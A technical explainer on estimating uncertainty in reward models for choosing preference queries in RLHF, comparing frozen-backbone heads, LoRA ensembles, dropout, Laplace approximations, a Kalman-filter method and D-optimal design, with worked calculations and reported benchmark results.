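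Freezing the backbone also makes retraining cheap. The features of a labelled response never change, so the system can save them and retrain the heads without running the backbone again. In the earlier example, replacing the five full members with five heads would cut the extra cost of selection from $207 to about $44, even if the team still trained one complete reward model at the end. Nearly all of the $44 would go to writing candidate responses. With eight GPUs, the labellers' total wait would fall from 5.1 hours to less than ten minutes.

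Heads that learn from the same labels and features can converge to nearly the same function. To prevent this, Melikidze and colleagues add two penalties to each head's training loss:

γ × [R(A) + R(B)]² + ζ × (distance from the head's starting weights)²

The second is the same kind of penalty that Dwaracherla and colleagues used to keep members different from one another, and its strength ζ decreases during data collection. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on a setting the designer chooses. If ζ is too high, the heads keep disagreeing even about pairs people have already labelled.

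The first penalty keeps scores centred on zero. Without it, a constant difference between heads would look like disagreement in systems that measure uncertainty separately for each response.

### Adapters that change the features

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also keeps the backbone's original weights frozen, but adds a small trainable correction to its weight matrices. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the correction has

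16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters

compared with 16.8 million in W. If a backbone has 32 layers and the designer adapts four such matrices in each, one ensemble member adds 16.8 million parameters and ten add 168 million.

Each adapter changes the computation from the first layers onwards, so each member produces its own features. The members can therefore disagree about what a response contains as well as how good it is. However, each member needs a separate pass through the backbone. Training takes about two-thirds of the compute of full training, because it skips only the gradients for the frozen weights. LoRA mainly saves memory, and an ensemble of adapters is still slow. *RewardUQ* tested small heads on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters, but tested its eight-adapter ensemble only up to 4 billion because of the compute it needed.

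Low-rank ensembles also lose some diversity. A low-rank correction can change the features in only a limited number of directions, and all the members start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that sharing a pretrained model hides disagreement even among fully fine-tuned members.

### Dropout and epistemic networks

Clarke and Shin and colleagues tried dropout in place of an ensemble. Dropout needs only one trained network, and its predictions share every weight and differ only in which units are turned off.

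If dropout acts just before a linear last layer, the spread has a simple formula. Let q be the share of features switched off, wᵢ the weight on feature i, and Δzᵢ the difference between the two responses on that feature. If both responses use the same random mask and the remaining features are scaled up to compensate, the variance of the reward gap is

q / (1 − q) × Σ (wᵢ Δzᵢ)²

This formula does not include the number of labels, so more labels change the spread only by changing the weights. With q = 0.1, a pair whose gap of 3 comes from a single feature has a standard deviation of 1, even if thousands of labels support that feature's weight. Dropout in earlier layers has no such simple formula, but this case shows why its spread can be a poor guide to how much the model would learn from more labels. This also fits the results of Shin and colleagues, in which dropout usually did worse than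 random selection.

*RewardUQ* applies dropout to a language model trained with DPO, just before the layer that assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The implicit reward is based on how much more likely the trained model makes a response than the original model did. The backbone runs once, but the large last layer runs 20 times at every position in the response, once for each dropout mask, which takes far more computation than running 20 small heads.

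An epistemic network is more general than any of these methods. It takes a randomly drawn index as an extra input, and each value of the index gives one plausible reward function. The index is the member's number in an ensemble and the mask in dropout. Melikidze and colleagues describe their reward model as an epistemic network, but they implement it as heads on a frozen backbone, so it has the strengths and limits of that design. Other designs feed a list of random numbers into a small network beside the backbone. These can produce any number of predictions from one backbone pass, which reduces the sampling noise that comes from having only three ensemble members. All the predictions still depend on the same features and small network.

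### A Gaussian around one fit

The Laplace approximation trains a single model and then measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best fit. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the labels have pinned down that combination of weights. If it is nearly flat, many values remain plausible. The method treats the posterior as a Gaussian distribution centred on the best fit, with covariance H⁻¹. For a linear last layer,

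H = Σ p(1 − p) Δz Δzᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over labelled pairs, Δz is the difference between the two responses' features, p is the predicted probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The variance of the reward gap for a new pair is

Δzᵀ H⁻¹ Δz

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and people have labelled 100 pairs that differ by 1 in only the first feature, each with p = 0.5. Each label adds 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of H, so the diagonal entries are 26 and 1. A new pair that differs by 1 in only the first feature has a variance of 1/26, or about 0.04, while one that differs by 1 in only the second has a variance of 1. A system that selects the pair with the higher variance would therefore select the second. This variance shrinks as labels accumulate, unlike the dropout variance.

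For all 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so designers usually apply the method only to the last layer. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use a head with about 512 parameters, for which H has about 262,000 entries. H stays the same size as labels arrive, whereas the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries. On a ten-dimensional artificial optimisation problem, their Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the Laplace method completed all 4,000.

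To choose a query, their system draws one plausible set of last-layer weights and takes the response that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival response by a weighted mix of the rival's strength and the variance of the predicted preference between the two responses. The weight α ranges from 0 (variance alone) to 1 (strength alone).

Cercola and colleagues tested this on a 70-million-parameter language model, with a larger reward model in place of a human labeller. With 1,400 labels and three runs per method, the reward model reached 56.1% accuracy using random pairs and between 57.7% and 59.7% using the five settings of α. With 3,500 labels, the best setting reached 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random pairs, but this was a single run. Random selection did worse than it had with fewer labels, so chance probably accounts for part of the gap.

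The best setting in the larger test was α = 1, which ignores the variance when choosing the second response. Uncertainty still affected the choice of the first response, so the rule resembles the double Thompson sampling that worked well for Dwaracherla and colleagues. The experiment did not include an ensemble. Training also changed about 6 million parameters in the model's last two layers, but the Laplace step covered only the small head, so the uncertainty estimate left out most of the trained parameters.

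### What a frozen backbone cannot reveal

Reward heads that share a frozen backbone cannot disagree about anything that the backbone's features do not represent. If two responses have the same features, Δz is zero and so is the Laplace variance. Every head then gives both responses the same score and predicts exactly 0.5, however many heads there are.

Suppose two answers to a medical question are identical except that one recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other 50. If the backbone's features at the last token barely reflect the dose, the heads will score the two answers almost equally. Ensemble members that train all their layers could each learn to detect the dose, and could disagree about it until they had enough labels.

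A label on this pair would teach the heads almost nothing, so leaving it out does them little harm. The omission does more harm when a team uses the heads to choose queries and then trains a complete reward model on the answers, as Melikidze and colleagues do. The complete model could have learned from comparisons of doses, but the heads would seldom have selected any.

A pretrained backbone may also represent two qualities with a single feature. If one feature rises with both length and thoroughness, the heads can disagree about how much to reward it, but not about which of the two qualities people like.

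### How RewardUQ compares the methods

*RewardUQ* tests how much the features matter by running the same methods on two kinds of backbone. One is the general-purpose Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other is Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

The researchers compared 20 small heads, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 masks, and a Laplace approximation on a linear head. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 preference pairs, and also trained on two other sets of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They ran the final test on RewardBench.

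Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u for every response, which together give an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The researchers then combine accuracy and confidence into a ranking score:

score = C / [a + 0.2(1 − a)] − W / [(1 − a) + 0.2a]

Here a is the share of pairs on which the method is right, C is the share on which it is confident and right, and W is the share on which it is confident and wrong. They also measure calibration in two ways, by comparing the predicted probabilities with how often the preferred response wins, and by checking how far those frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds.

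Suppose a method is right on 80% of pairs, with 50% confidently right and 4% confidently wrong. It scores 0.48. If it reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and it would score only 0.40, so useful uncertainty raises the score. But a method that is right on 90% of pairs and reports no uncertainty scores 0.62, so the ranking depends heavily on accuracy. The researchers limited this effect by discarding settings that were badly calibrated on the validation data before ranking the rest.

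No method came first everywhere. The choice of backbone and its size mattered most:

- On the general-purpose backbones, small heads and the Laplace method did worse than adapters and dropout, both of which also adjust the backbone.
- On the backbones already trained as reward models, small heads and the Laplace method improved greatly.
- The Laplace method ranked highest in most settings, but small heads beat it on UltraFeedback.
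- Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

The first two results are consistent with frozen features limiting the methods that use less compute. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for rewards. However, someone had to supply the 26 million preference pairs for that tuning. A team with a few thousand expert labels benefits from them only if its experts judge responses by qualities that the tuning taught the backbone to represent. Adapters may therefore be worth their extra passes in a specialised field.

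Calibration differed less between methods. The error in predicted probabilities was typically below 0.10 for all of them, though it rose sharply for the set of small heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter backbone.

The comparison includes no ensemble of complete reward models, so it cannot show how much accuracy or disagreement the substitutes lose relative to one. The researchers also left out query selection to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation. A high rank means a method is often confidently right and seldom confidently wrong, but disagreement sampling requires the most uncertain pairs to be the ones that teach the model most.

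### A Kalman filter in 200 dimensions

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared how well the methods choose queries, using simulated robots. Their method, Preference EKF, tracks uncertainty with an extended Kalman filter, a technique from navigation and signal processing that updates an estimate each time a measurement arrives.

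A Kalman filter on every weight would need a covariance matrix with an entry for each pair of weights. The robot reward models had two layers of 64 units, and the 4,096 weights between those layers alone would require almost 17 million entries. Preference EKF instead works in a small subspace:

1. It trains the network on eight labelled pairs for 420 steps and keeps 200 snapshots of the weights along the way.
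2. It finds the 200 main directions in which the snapshots vary. From then on, the weights can move only along these directions.
3. It starts with a Gaussian distribution over the 200 coordinates, whose covariance matrix has 40,000 entries.
4. After each answer, it updates the mean and covariance once, without going back to earlier labels.
5. To choose the next query, it draws 100 sets of coordinates, converts each into a full set of weights, and computes the BALD score from their predictions.

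A case with one coordinate shows how the update works. Let Σ be its variance, V the assumed noise variance in an answer, and g the rate at which the reward gap changes with the coordinate. The predicted probability p changes at the rate h = p(1 − p)g, and an answer y (1 or 0) moves the estimate by

Σh / (h²Σ + V) × (y − p)

Zhou and Biyik set Σ = V = 0.07. With g = 2 and p = 0.5, the answer then moves the estimate by 0.2 and reduces the variance from 0.07 to 0.056. If p is 0.99 and the labeller picks the other clip, the estimate moves by only 0.02. Ordinary training on the Bradley-Terry loss instead makes its largest updates after surprising answers. The filter's small updates after such answers protect it from mistaken labels, which made up 5% to 15% of the labels in these experiments, but they also slow recovery when the model is confidently wrong.

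The main test covered 12 tasks with 12 runs each. After the eight starting labels, every method chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000, and a program answered them. The score reflects how quickly the reward model learned to assign high probabilities to the correct answers for new pairs. Each method had one version that chose queries with BALD and another that chose them at random.

| Method | Gain from choosing queries | p-value for the gain | Score compared with Preference EKF, both choosing queries | Running time when choosing queries |
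|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0 | 12 minutes |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | under 0.001 | −0.05 | roughly 5 times as long |
| Dropout, 100 masks | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 | longer |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 | 355 minutes |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | under 0.001 | −0.01 | 780 minutes |

Last-layer sampling draws weights from the posterior using a long random walk that has to restart after every answer. The Laplace method was slow here because it covered the whole network and retrained on all the labels each time.

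With 68 labels, the method of fitting the reward model mattered more than the choice of queries. Preference EKF had the best average score, and with random queries it scored only 0.01 lower, still 0.04 above the ensemble with selected queries. Selection improved the ensemble's score more than any other method's, but the ensemble still finished behind because it learned much less from random queries. Zhou and Biyik suggest that Preference EKF may overfit less to the first few labels.

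The running times depend on the update procedure as well as the method. The ensemble retrained on every label so far after each answer, while Preference EKF made one update. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to a similar amount of computation per answer, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace method failed to learn the preferences.

In a separate test with three runs, adding members also helped the ensemble, raising the typical probability it gave the correct answers to new queries from 0.60 with five members to 0.74 with 100. For Preference EKF, that probability was 0.80 with five samples and 0.77 with 100. Dropout stayed below 0.5 in both cases, which is worse than guessing.

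Several other results show the method's limits. When Zhou and Biyik replaced BALD with disagreement or entropy, Preference EKF did no better with chosen queries than with random ones. On labels from many human annotators, no method predicted the answers well, and none gained from choosing queries. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Agents trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods.

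Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models. One obstacle is the matrix that converts 200 coordinates into a full set of weights, which would have 1.6 trillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. In their image experiments, they applied the filter only to a head on a frozen backbone. That solves the storage problem, but the ensemble again can't detect what the frozen features fail to capture.

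### Choosing queries by experimental design

With a linear head, a system can score queries without drawing any sample predictions. The matrix H from the Laplace method is the Fisher information in the labels collected so far, plus the penalty term. Statisticians who plan experiments have long chosen measurements to make such a matrix as large as possible. One common measure of its size is the determinant, and a plan that maximises it is called D-optimal. Adding a query with feature difference Δz multiplies the determinant by

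1 + p(1 − p) × Δzᵀ H⁻¹ Δz

The best next query therefore has the largest product of p(1 − p) and the variance of the reward gap. When uncertainty is small, this gives the same ranking as BALD. Under the Gaussian approximation, the expected information gain in bits is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor above. So for a linear reward, one matrix replaces the ensemble.

In the earlier example, a query about the well-covered first feature multiplies the determinant by 1.01, and one about the second feature multiplies it by 1.25. Because the increase depends on the features and the current prediction, but not on the labeller's answer, the system can update H as soon as it selects a query. Selecting the second-feature query reduces the variance of an exact copy from 1 to 0.8. The system can fill a batch by repeating this step, which makes near-duplicates less likely to be selected and avoids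 the long calculation over combinations of answers that BatchBALD requires.

The factor p(1 − p) changes as the model learns, so an exact update requires recomputing the whole sum. *RewardUQ* follows Das and colleagues in leaving this factor out. H then depends only on which pairs people have compared, so a team with a fixed pool could choose all its queries before collecting any answers, without retraining the model. However, the method cannot adapt to the answers, and it treats balanced and lopsided comparisons alike. Even so, this simplified version is the Laplace method that ranked highest in most of the *RewardUQ* settings.

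Design methods also come with guarantees that ensembles lack. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 shows that a D-optimal plan also minimises the largest prediction variance over all the candidates. For n labels and d features, the variance of any candidate's reward gap is then at most

d / (n × κ)

where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the pool. With 4,096 features and perfectly balanced comparisons, κ is 0.25, and guaranteeing a standard deviation of 0.5 takes about 65,500 labels. If some pairs have a reward gap of 5, κ falls to 0.0066 and the number rises to about 2.5 million. Real preferences may depend on far fewer than 4,096 combinations of features, so the labels needed in practice could be much lower, but the theorem does not promise this.

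An instance-dependent guarantee is based on the difficulty of the particular problem rather than the worst case. Telling which of two responses is better requires the standard deviation of the estimated gap between them to be well below the true gap. If it must be at most half the true gap, comparing the two responses directly takes about 20 labels when the gap is 1 and about 1,600 when it is 0.1. A plan built around these gaps uses few labels on clearly bad responses and more on the close contenders. But nobody knows the gaps in advance, so the learner has to estimate them, revise the plan and collect more labels, which brings back the rounds of labelling that a fixed plan avoids.

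Both kinds of guarantee require strong assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of the chosen features, and people must share one set of preferences and answer independently according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If the features leave out something people care about, more labels will shrink the calculated variance but not the error caused by the omission. The candidate pool must also stay the same, so a plan can become outdated as the policy changes.
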